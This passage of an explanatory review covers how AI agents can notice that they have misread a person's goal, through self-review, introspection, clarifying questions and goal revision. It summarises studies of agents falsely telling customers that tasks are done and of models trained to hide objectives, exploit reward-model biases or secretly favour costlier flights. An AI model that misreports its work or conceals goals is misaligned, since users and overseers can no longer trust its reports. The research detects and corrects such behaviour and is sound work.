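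A second model's opinion is worth less if it tends to be wrong in the same cases as the agent. Suppose each misreads 20 requests in 100. If their mistakes are independent, the second model will correctly read about 16 of the 20 requests that the agent misread, and the two will disagree about those. They will also disagree about 16 or so requests that only the second model misread, so a disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong. If both learned the same habits from similar text, they may misread the same 20 requests and never disagree.

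"Finding the error" can also mean different things. A model might:

- notice that its work departs from the instruction (the manager asked for euros and the table is in dollars)
- report the goal it is acting on ("I'm building a table for July to September")
- judge that this goal isn't what the principal meant (she wanted August to October)

Experiments show that models can notice departures from an instruction, though they often need something to direct their attention to the problem. They can also report some of the goals they have learned, but not reliably. There is much less evidence that they can judge a goal to be wrong, and the circularity argument applies most directly to that judgment.

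### Rechecking an answer

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

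Earlier studies had reported that language models improved their answers by reviewing them, but Huang and colleagues found that some of these gains came from new information given to the model. Some studies had used the correct answers to tell the model when to stop reviewing, and with that help GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%. Another study, which used a writing task, had explained the task more fully in the request to review than in the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before reviewing and 75.1% after.

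Having copies of the same model debate their answers added little. Copies of an OpenAI model that debated over two rounds, using nine responses per problem, got 83.0% of the maths problems right, while a majority vote among nine separate responses got 88.2%.

These models date from 2023. Newer models trained to reason at length often correct themselves as they go, and *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) suggests that their training data is the reason. In most of the ordinary chat-model training datasets that Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on". The typical example contained 30 of them in one large dataset generated by reasoning models, and 170 in another.

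### Whose mistake it appears to be

Tsui also tested whether models miss their own errors because they don't know any better. The method was to plant the same mistake, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, and then let the model continue. Tsui measured the difference as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's ÷ accuracy when it is the user's)

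If a model reaches the right answer after 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of identical errors of its own, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop in its success rate. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge they needed but weren't using it.

The result was less encouraging for errors that models had made themselves. Tsui took mistakes that models had left uncorrected and showed them to the same models as if someone else had made them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Unlike a planted error, which conflicts with what the model knows, a model's own error may follow from what it knows. An agent's misreading of its principal is its own error, so these low figures are probably the better guide to how often it would catch one.

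Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, studied whether models point out an error when asked to look for one. They planted a wrong step in a model's reasoning and told the model to audit that reasoning. In some trials they also repeated the step, word for word, as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the system's memory. The table gives the share of trials in which the model said the step was wrong.

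| Model and task | Only in its own reasoning | Repeated as a user message | Repeated as a memory entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0% | 60% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 17% | 43% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53% | 93% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B, maths | 77% | 93% | 93% |

At least one of the labels made a significant difference in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. The exceptions included gpt-oss-20B, a reasoning model that already flagged most of the errors. Warning Qwen2.5-72B that its previous thoughts might contain errors didn't help, and repeating the step inside its own reasoning made little difference.

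Models often reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong step, and relabelling the step had little effect on their final answers. Flagging the step still matters, because a person or another agent who reads the log may otherwise rely on it. But relabelling works only if somebody already knows which step to relabel, as Chen and colleagues did because they had planted the wrong step themselves.

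A label can also make a model too trusting. Qwen2.5-72B normally adopted a false claim from its memory in 3.3% of trials, but it did so in 70% when Chen and colleagues told it to treat the memory as true and not to verify it. A handover note that presents an inherited goal as settled might have a similar effect on the next agent.

### Noticing a departure from the instruction

Agents sometimes report that they have done what the principal asked when they haven't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs in which models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, handled simulated customer-service requests. In nearly half of the failed airline and retail tasks, the agent told the customer the job was done. In telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, this happened in only 3% of failures. Advani cautions that other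 differences between the tasks could explain the gap.

A second model that reads the conversation isn't much help. Advani had five models judge whether agents had succeeded, and measured the chance that a judge would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best judge reached 0.64. Giving it the full task specification didn't improve this. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. The judges tended to accept an agent's claim of success when its closing message was confident, so their verdicts depended partly on the agent's own account.

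An agent that has made a mistake can take an accurate log as evidence that it succeeded. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports that of 1,074 simulated tasks agents declared finished, 393 contained a wrong value that the system had confirmed as saved.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of three open models to recognise runs that were heading for a false report. When the classifier flagged a run, the system told the agent to check whether it had evidence for its progress and whether it had used a substitute source without saying so. This reduced false reports by 40.6% on average, so the agents could often produce a more honest report once they were told to check.

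An agent may also recognise a failure and not mention it, so its silence doesn't show that it missed the error. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model 20 times on number puzzles, rewarding only correct answers. The models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. The researchers found that a model can fail at any of three stages: checking its answer, starting to report a failure, and completing the admission.

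A more independent check begins with the agent's actions. *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) describes a method that pauses an agent before a risky step, such as clicking "Buy Now". A language model infers from the agent's actions what task it seems to be carrying out, then compares that task with the user's instruction. In one case, a user wanted blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches, and the agent was about to buy shades that could be cut to size. The model inferred that the agent was shopping for custom-cut shades, which didn't satisfy the request. The method beat the alternatives in 11 of 12 settings.

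Fang and colleagues assume that the user's instruction is clear, so their check can detect that an agent has departed from an instruction but not that it has misunderstood one. If an agent built a calendar-quarter table, the model would probably infer that the agent's task was to report third-quarter revenue. This matches the manager's words, so the agent would pass the check.

### Reporting a goal learned in training

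A goal that an agent learned in training may not appear in its instructions or notes. To report that goal, the agent would need some knowledge of itself, which some experiments suggest models have. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned (further trained) models to make risky choices. When asked about their attitude to risk, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned two OpenAI models to weigh the features of different options in randomly chosen proportions. The models could report these proportions accurately without seeing any of their own choices.

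A model's description of itself can also change when its behaviour does. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, 2026) trained GPT-4.1 models in a way that made them broadly harmful, then reversed this with further training. The models rated themselves as significantly more harmful after the first training than before it or after the second.

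But models do much worse at predicting their own ordinary behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared 12 models' predictions with their behaviour in nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user pushed back, and how this varied by subject. The table gives the average correlation between predictions and behaviour, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

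| What the researchers asked | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about capable AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, with the exact test questions | 0.35 |

The models seem to have been describing AI assistants in general. They also reported less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Larger models did not predict their own behaviour significantly better than smaller ones.

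These findings may be consistent with the earlier ones. Betley's, Plunkett's and Vaugrante's teams each used training to change a particular trait and then asked the model about it. Blandfort and Pawar asked about tendencies that came from a model's whole training, and how these varied between situations. A wrong goal that an agent picked up accidentally could resemble either case.

### Models with hidden objectives

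In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit biases in a reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, studied an open reconstruction of that model with 52 known behaviours. When asked 100 general questions about itself, the reconstruction admitted to two of these behaviours.

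Shenoy and colleagues then attached an "introspection adapter", a small set of extra weights, to the model. They had trained the adapter on hundreds of other models with planted behaviours so that it would make each model describe its own behaviours. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of the 52 behaviours but never the objective behind them, which was to get high scores from the reward model.

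Outside investigators can find things a model won't admit. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country. The models often confessed when asked, until the researchers trained them not to. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations when the investigator could only chat with the model. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had the model continue text outside the chat format.

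The investigator could see some behaviours, such as flattery, in the models' ordinary replies without needing a confession. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter succeeded 59% of the time on the same models, close to the best result Sheshadri and colleagues had reported.

Confessions can also be false. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no planted quirk "confessed" to specific bad goals, and its answers depended largely on the question. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter made models claim to underperform deliberately in 15.8% of responses, though their planted behaviour was different. A developer therefore needs to compare a confession with the model's behaviour.

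### Training models to confess

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to be more honest about its goals without any examples about goals. They fine-tuned it on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was correct.

Li and colleagues then gave the model longer tasks with a secret objective. For example, it had to book only American Airlines flights, though they were far more expensive, and hide this from the user. They scored its confessions with F1, which is 1 if a model admits to every hidden objective and never confesses to one it doesn't have. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0 because it always denied having a hidden objective, while the fine-tuned version scored 0.98. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task. But the fine-tuned model still pursued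 its secret objectives about as successfully as before.

The secret objective was in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat it. A goal that exists only in the model's weights is harder to report, as the reward-model example suggests. Honesty also doesn't make an agent aware of a misreading. An honest agent that has misunderstood its manager would say, and believe, that it is working on her third-quarter report and has no other objective.

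### Judging that the goal is wrong

None of these experiments directly tested whether a model can conclude that it has misunderstood its principal. The closest evidence comes from models that still had a standard the error hadn't affected. Vaugrante and colleagues' training made models more harmful but apparently left their idea of harm intact, so the models could still apply it to themselves. Most of the newer models that took over GPT-4o-mini's portfolio could identify the right goal from the system prompt, even though many kept the wrong stocks.

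The manager's request is harder because an agent can't tell from general knowledge whether her company's third quarter starts in July or August. It can recognize that both are possible, which is a reason to look for more evidence.

An agent could make its review less circular by having separate copies of the model examine the manager's request and the agent's work. One fresh copy would read the manager's messages and files, but not the table or the agent's notes, and write down what she seems to want. Another would see only the table and infer what the agent was trying to produce. If the first wrote "August to October" and the second "July to September", the agent would know that it might have misread her.

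The copies would still share defaults, so if nothing in the files mentioned the accounting year, both would probably write "July to September". The comparison also would not reveal an error that leaves no trace in the evidence, as with the log that recorded archiving and deleting as the same action.

But the manager can catch the mistake even if the agent can't. If the agent writes "July to September" at the top of the table, the manager can see straight away that the months are wrong.

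## When to ask the principal

The simplest way for the agent to find out which quarters its manager wants is to ask her. But every question interrupts her and holds up the work, and answering questions about every detail could take her as long as building the table herself.

### What a question is worth

When the manager opened her February-to-April file, the agent became 72% sure that she wanted fiscal quarters. Suppose the table takes 30 actions to build, and all 30 are wasted if the agent has chosen the wrong quarters. If it goes ahead without asking, its expected loss is:

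0.28 × 30 = 8.4 actions

Suppose also that a question uses the equivalent of 2 actions and that her answer settles the matter. The answer would prevent an expected loss of 8.4 actions, which is called the *value of information*. Subtracting the 2 for the question, asking saves 6.4 actions on average. With these numbers, the agent should ask whenever it sees more than a 2 in 30 chance, or about 7%, that it is wrong.

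The principal's answer is worth less the later it comes. Once the agent has spent 20 actions on the table, her answer can save only the last 10, so it is worth 2.8 actions. After 24 actions it is worth 1.7, which is less than asking the question takes.

The agent bases these calculations on its own probabilities, which may be badly wrong. If it is mistakenly certain that she wants calendar quarters, it concludes that an answer is worth 0 × 30 = 0 actions and that asking would waste 2, when asking would save the whole table. An agent that has ruled out the true goal therefore sees no reason to ask, even though it has the most to gain from asking.

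The wording of a question can also leave out the true goal. If the manager wants the past twelve months and the agent asks, "Fiscal or calendar quarters?", she may pick the closer one. The open question "Which months should the table cover?" takes no longer to answer and would reveal the mistake. But an agent that expects only "fiscal" or "calendar" as the answer will calculate that both questions are equally useful. It needs some other reason to ask the open one, such as low situational confidence in every goal it is considering.

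### What missing information costs

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents lose when an instruction leaves something out, and how much they recover by asking. The tasks came from three existing test sets covering software tool use, office work at a simulated company, and code repair. A language model split each instruction into pieces and marked those that seemed most important and hardest to guess. The researchers then deleted one or two pieces and ran agents on what was left.

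Deleting words from a task can turn it into a different but complete one. "Find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", which an agent can still do. Pu and colleagues filtered out such cases and kept 285 incomplete tasks. A second language model, which knew the missing details, played the user.

The table shows how four of the five models did on the tool-use tasks. A model counted as successful if at least one of its three attempts succeeded.

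| Model | Full instructions | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, could ask | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The scores were perfect partly because the researchers kept only tasks that three leading models had already solved. Even so, none of the models recovered everything it had lost. On code repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of attempts and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and rose from 69% to 91%.

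A vague phrase may do more harm than a missing detail. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with words such as "the file", agents often made a confident but wrong assumption. They may notice more easily when the detail is deleted completely. "The third quarter" is also vague, but it seems to need no explanation.

### Asking early enough

Gulati and colleagues used 84 of the LHAW tasks to measure how quickly an answer loses its value. They stopped the agents from asking questions and supplied the missing information at a chosen point, in a message beginning with words like "By the way, I should have mentioned". They set the timing of each message as a percentage of the number of actions the agent needed with full instructions.

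| What was missing | From the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, in tool-use tasks | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Data source, in tool-use tasks | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, in code repair | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through a run was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it at 70% didn't help. These runs were only 6 to 20 actions long, so 10% means the first or second action. Information about where to find the data lost its value more slowly. Gulati and colleagues suggest that an agent can partly make up for not knowing the data source by looking around, while nearly every step depends on the goal.

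They conclude that an answer after the halfway point is worse than none, but their code-repair results contradict this, since agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through still did much better than those that never learned it. In the office tasks, the timing of goal information made no clear difference, though agents completed only 20% of those tasks even with full instructions. The steep drop in the first row comes from just 18 combinations of model and task, so it shows only that an early answer can matter a great deal.

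The researchers also ran 300 sessions of office tasks in which models could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions and, on average, first asked 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, typically at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. One of GPT-5.2's questions was "Should I use the FY25 Q1 data or the calendar year Q1?" This is the right question for the manager's agent to ask, but it should ask before it is nearly halfway through the job.

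### What should trigger a question

A developer can train a model to ask when an answer would tell it a lot. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, did this with a small "clarifier", a 1.7-billion-parameter model that watches an agent serve simulated retail and airline customers and can step in with a question. In training, they rewarded each question like this:

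reward = average log-probability of the true goal's words after the answer − the same average before the question

If an answer raises the typical word's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Staying silent earns 0, and a question that only distracts the model can earn a negative reward. The simulated customer gave details only in reply to specific questions, so the clarifier couldn't earn rewards by asking something general like "Can you tell me more?"

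Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model more than four times the size asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered the success rate to 23.0%. When Deng and colleagues instead rewarded questions that an AI judge considered good, one agent's success rate on airline tasks fell from 14.3% to 8.0%.

The gains look modest partly because missing information wasn't the agents' main problem. One agent, Qwen3-8B, succeeded 18% of the time even when it had the customer's full goal from the start, and the clarifier brought its success rate to 17.8%. The method also requires the true goal during training, which developers rarely know for real users.

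The question with the highest information gain may not have the highest value of information. If the agent thinks the manager is equally likely to want blue or green column headings, asking about the colour would remove more uncertainty than asking about quarters, which it is already 72% sure of. But fixing the wrong colour takes one action, while fixing the wrong quarters takes 30. Deng and colleagues' reward treats every part of the stated goal alike, regardless of how serious a mistake about it would be.

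Another approach is to separate an agent's doubt about its next action from its doubt about the request. An agent shopping for a shirt may report low confidence because hundreds of shirts fit the description, or because the user never mentioned a size. Only the missing size is a good reason to ask. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had models give two scores before each action, one for how likely the action was to help and one for how incomplete the request seemed. If the incompleteness score reached 0.5, the agent had to ask.

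Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which had details removed. On the household tasks, using the two scores instead of a single confidence score improved F1 by 73%. F1 here is higher when a model asks about incomplete requests and leaves complete ones alone. But the models behaved very differently at the same threshold. GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 48% of the incomplete household requests and almost never on a complete one. DeepSeek-v3.2 asked for clarification on 93% of the incomplete ones, but about four in ten of the requests it asked about were complete.

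Better questions didn't lead to more finished tasks. Average success across all benchmarks fell from 28.6% with the single score to 27.0% with two. In the failed runs, Matsnev often found the agent reasoning at length about whether the request was complete and only briefly about what to do next.

Both triggers still depend on how the agent understands the request. In Matsnev's reliability tests, GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its actual success rate on every benchmark. An agent that takes "third quarter" to mean July to September, and sees no other possible meaning, will score the manager's request as complete.

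### Asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations

An agent that learned the wrong goal in training may never doubt that goal, but it might still notice that its surroundings have changed. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Danesh and colleagues tested whether noticing this is enough for an agent to know when to ask for help. They used CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin is always at the end of the level during training. Agents tend to learn to run to the end instead of to the coin, so they may run past the coin when it is somewhere else.

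The researchers let the agent ask a supervisor for help in situations that seemed unfamiliar, and compared several methods for deciding when to ask. Asking consistently improved the agent's performance. However, the methods that relied on the agent's internal state asked only after the agent had already gone wrong. Further tests suggested that the agent had learned to ignore the coin and didn't represent it internally at all, even though the coin's new position was the one thing that should have prompted a question.

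Gulati and colleagues cite a proof by Plaut, Zhu and Russell that, in general, the number of times an agent asks for help must grow in proportion to how long it works, or it risks catastrophe. When the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn, Plaut and colleagues give a method that asks less and less often over time.

### What can go wrong after the question

The calculations for the quarterly table assumed that the agent would understand the manager's answer correctly. In the LHAW experiments, an AI judge found that agents misinterpreted the user's reply in 8% to 30% of the runs in which they asked something. If the manager's agent misinterprets her answer one time in five, its expected loss after asking is 0.2 × 30 = 6 actions, plus 2 for the question. The total of 8 is only slightly less than the 8.4 it would expect to lose by not asking.

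The most common fault Pu and colleagues found was in the questions themselves, usually because the agent had combined several into one. In an example from *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user wanted a program that describes the wind in words such as "breezy" or "cold". The agent asked in a single message about temperature units, the cutoffs for each word, and the style of the phrases. The user said the units weren't specified and a simple phrase would do. The agent never asked about the cutoffs again and made up its own, and the program failed its tests. With a more helpful simulated user, the same agent got the cutoffs and passed.

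Xie and colleagues found this case by searching for types of user that make a particular agent fail. A language model repeatedly rewrote the simulated user's personality, keeping versions that lowered the agent's success rate while the user stayed honest and the task stayed possible. They tested seven agents on four kinds of task, and the success rate fell in all 28 combinations, by a median of 22.9 percentage points. People who checked 150 of the failures judged the task valid in 148 and identified a mistake by the agent in 143.

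Some of these users don't correct an agent's assumption. They might accept a plausible suggestion with "that should be fine", or encourage the agent to get started. Xie and colleagues list uncorrected assumptions among the behaviours behind the failures, and in those cases the agent often went on to trust something the user had said without checking it. If the manager's agent asks, "Shall I use the standard quarters?", she may well say yes, meaning the ones her company always uses, and the agent will have her approval for the wrong table. A question that named the months, such as "August to October?", would have been harder to approve by mistake.

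A principal's answers can also be wrong. In Sikes and Sreedharan's planning puzzles, the language model playing the person sometimes answered that there were no goals beyond those already listed. It didn't account for the fact that the model asking the question couldn't see the full list. Real people probably make the same mistake when they forget what an agent doesn't know. Asking more questions didn't make up for these wrong answers. Mistral's model asked roughly six questions per puzzle, the most of the three models tested, but its share of fully correct answers on the block puzzles rose from 3% before the questions to 7% after.

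*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao et al., 2026) combines several of these problems in a benchmark called Drift-Bench++. Its simulated users begin with a faulty request, which might omit a requirement or rest on a false belief. Each question uses up some of their limited patience, and a rejected proposal uses up more. When their patience runs out, the agent has to act on what it knows. Users can also change their minds without saying so, sometimes because a question made them reconsider.

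| Task | No questions | Told simply to ask | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 52.5% | 54.8% | 58.0% |
| Retail customer service | 49.9% | 67.6% | 71.6% |
| Airline customer service | 46.6% | 55.3% | 59.5% |

In 31% of the shopping tasks, the agent that was simply told to ask succeeded without finding out everything the user wanted. In another 19%, it found out everything and then succeeded. One published method for choosing questions scored 45.6%, which was worse than not asking at all.

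Zhang and colleagues also examined 16,596 sessions with a commercial agent. Where two judges agreed, they found some mismatch between what the user asked for and what the user wanted in 23.7% of sessions. Those sessions took more tool calls and received lower ratings. Mismatches are common enough to matter, though most sessions would not have needed a question about one.

### Delegation and irreversible steps

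People delegate work so that they don't have to think about it. If the manager's table leaves 20 details open and the agent asks about each one, the questions take 40 actions, more than building the whole table wrongly would. Pu and colleagues say that too many questions also reduce a user's trust. They can hurt the work too. When Deng and colleagues let their clarifier ask more often, success rose at first, then levelled off or fell.

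Agents can adjust how often they ask questions if they are told how busy the user is. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help, or that the user was very busy and should not be disturbed over minor details. Over 300 runs, the agent asked 124 questions with the busy user, down from 266 with the available one, but the share of subtasks it completed also fell, from 65% to 56%.

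For steps that are easy to undo, the agent often doesn't need to wait for an answer. It can write "I'm using August to October" and carry on, and the manager can stop it if that's wrong. She only has to glance at the message, and she can catch a mistake even if the agent has no doubts.

Some mistakes can't be easily undone. Sikes and Sreedharan describe someone who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the checking account, which triggers overdraft fees the person can't cover. Notifying the person after the payment wouldn't prevent those fees.

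By the same calculation, asking is worthwhile when a mistake would take far more work to fix than a wrong column heading. Suppose the manager's agent is about to delete last year's sales files, and replacing them would take 2,000 actions. If asking her counts as 2 actions, it is worthwhile when there is more than a 0.1% chance that she wants to keep the files, so even an agent that is 99% sure she doesn't should ask. The results from Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this. Asking helped much more in customer service, where the agent changes real orders and bookings, than in shopping searches, although the tasks differ in other ways too.

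An agent that is completely certain it understands the principal's goals would still delete the files, even if it was wrong. A developer can guard against this by requiring the principal's confirmation before every deletion, payment or outside message. This seems the best case for interrupting the principal, because the interruption depends on the type of action and not on the agent's opinion of its own understanding. The list of actions that need confirmation has to be short, or the principal will start approving requests without reading them.

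The request must also name the specific action the agent is about to take. The agent whose log recorded both archiving and deleting as "cleared folder" would ask, "Shall I clear the folder?" The manager, who always archives the files, would say yes even if the agent were about to delete them.

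## Revising the goal and repairing work done under the old one

The manager has told the agent that her table should start last November, and the agent accepts that it has misread her. If she had written "No, calendar quarters", the agent could have moved probability from one goal on its list to another. But a table of the past twelve months was not on the list, so the agent has to add that goal before evidence can raise its probability. It might give the new goal a prior of 0.10, scale down the others, and update on her reply again.

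| Goal | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past twelve months | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.0500 | 0.67 |
| Fiscal quarter | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.0195 | 0.26 |
| Calendar quarter | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.0050 | 0.07 |

The agent thought of this goal because of her reply, though, so the reply is a poor test of it. Her next message will be a better test.

The agent must also work out whether it misunderstood her or she changed her mind. When she first asked for the third quarter, she meant August to October, and the bank's email later made her want twelve months. If the agent concludes that "third quarter" is her name for the past year, it will get her next quarterly report wrong. Conversely, if it had built a table using calendar quarters and mistook her correction for a change of mind, it would fix the table but go back to calendar quarters next time.

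*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) distinguishes three things a user can do during a conversation. Someone who has asked for a restaurant in New York might reveal that she is vegan, revise the location to Brooklyn, or switch to asking the agent to book a table. Everything she said earlier still holds after a reveal, but after a revision the agent has to drop the value she changed and keep the rest.

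### Keeping an open list of goals

In a standard assistance game, the person has one goal, which never changes and comes from a list fixed in advance. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the *open-universe assistance game*, in which the person has a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change during the conversation. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to "vanilla cake for 12", and add "no dairy" after a question. The agent's reward is the number of current goals it has satisfied.

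Exact inference is impossible in practice when a goal can be any sentence, so Ma and colleagues approximate it with a method called GOOD (short for "goals from open-ended dialogue"). It uses language models for each step:

1. **Propose.** After each round of conversation, a model writes new sets of goals or rewrites old ones. It can include goals the person hasn't stated but probably has.
2. **Prune.** It removes sets that have become unlikely or irrelevant, including goals the agent has already achieved.
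3. **Rank.** A model compares sets two at a time and judges which is more likely, given the conversation. The winner gets two points for wins and the loser two points for losses.
4. **Act.** A planner receives the sets that rank high enough and chooses an action. It also sees the uncertain ones, so it can decide to talk about them instead.

A set ranks high enough if its estimated win rate is at least 85% and the estimate is precise enough:

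estimated win rate = (win points + 1) ÷ (win points + loss points + 2)

A set that has won its only two comparisons scores 5 ÷ 6, or 83%, and does not yet qualify. A third win raises its score to 7 ÷ 8, or 88%, which is enough. A set with one loss needs eight wins to qualify.

A set of goals can win often because the other sets are bad, so its win rate is not the probability that the person has those goals. GOOD partly guards against this by giving both sets a loss when the model judges them equally unlikely. A whole list of implausible goals can therefore fail, which serves some of the same purpose as situational confidence.

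Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot, and programming. Language models simulated users with profiles such as a busy marketing manager with a nut allergy, and other models scored the results. In every domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat agents that worked from the whole conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost per round. The gaps were larger for the robot and programming tasks than for groceries, where many different baskets would satisfy the user. This comparison favours GOOD because it uses the best of several versions, while each alternative had only one.

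A separate test shows that ranking candidate goals well can't help if the right goal isn't among them. The researchers treated the answers to 30 multiple-choice questions as candidate goals. When the right answer was on the list, pairwise ranking found it every time, while asking a model directly for the most likely goal or for probabilities succeeded 56% to 63% of the time. When a model had to write the candidates itself, pairwise ranking got 33% right, no better than the other methods.

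The same problem arose in robotics before language models could propose goals in words. In 2021, Bobu and colleagues had people teach a robot a missing feature by guiding its arm from places where the feature was strong to where it was weak, such as from directly above a laptop to well away from it. The robot could then learn how much the person cared about that feature. This method takes physical effort, but it can teach the robot a feature it previously had no way to represent.

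### Why language models stay with their first reading

A language model can usually represent the corrected goal but may not act on it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) cut complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one maths problem, the user first asked how long Jay would need to get ready for a snowball fight, then said in later messages that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses two every 15 minutes to melting.

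Across six kinds of task, 15 models scored on average 39% lower when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. When all the pieces came in one message, the models kept 95% of their original score, so rewording the instruction doesn't explain the drop. The models could often still do the tasks, but much less consistently. Their best runs were only 16% worse, while the gap between their best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled.

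Laban and colleagues trace the problem partly to early answers, in which a model fills gaps with assumptions and then builds on them. In maths and programming, conversations where the model first tried a full answer in the opening fifth averaged 30.9 out of 100, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the final fifth. The models chose when to answer, so some of this difference may come from the problems themselves. But even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from a full instruction, which suggests leftovers from earlier attempts remained in the code.

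*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether a model's earlier replies affect the outcome. It replayed finished conversations with the same user messages but replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". Replacing all of them raised scores by only 0.027 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Replies were then replaced one at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 64% of the conversations at least one improved the result. Some of these improvements could be luck, because each conversation was retried several times, but on a subset run with one model, the edits helped more than replaying the conversation unchanged. A few bad replies seem to cause much of the drop in scores.

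Laban's team found a smaller loss of accuracy in models from GPT-5 onwards, 33% compared with 39% in earlier models, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

These users only revealed details, but the users in Tack and colleagues' study also changed their minds. Each conversation contained two reveals, two revisions and two switches of task. By the end, the user's request was the same as the one the model had received in a single message. The table shows accuracy with the single message, then after the six changes.

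| Model | Maths | Database queries | Search | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% → 80.5% | 80% → 71% | 65% → 57% | 86% → 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% → 82% | 75% → 72% | 51% → 40% | 86% → 84% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5% → 79.5% | 75% → 68% | 55% → 52% | 86% → 72% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5% → 78.5% | 76% → 53% | 36% → 15% | 76% → 76% |

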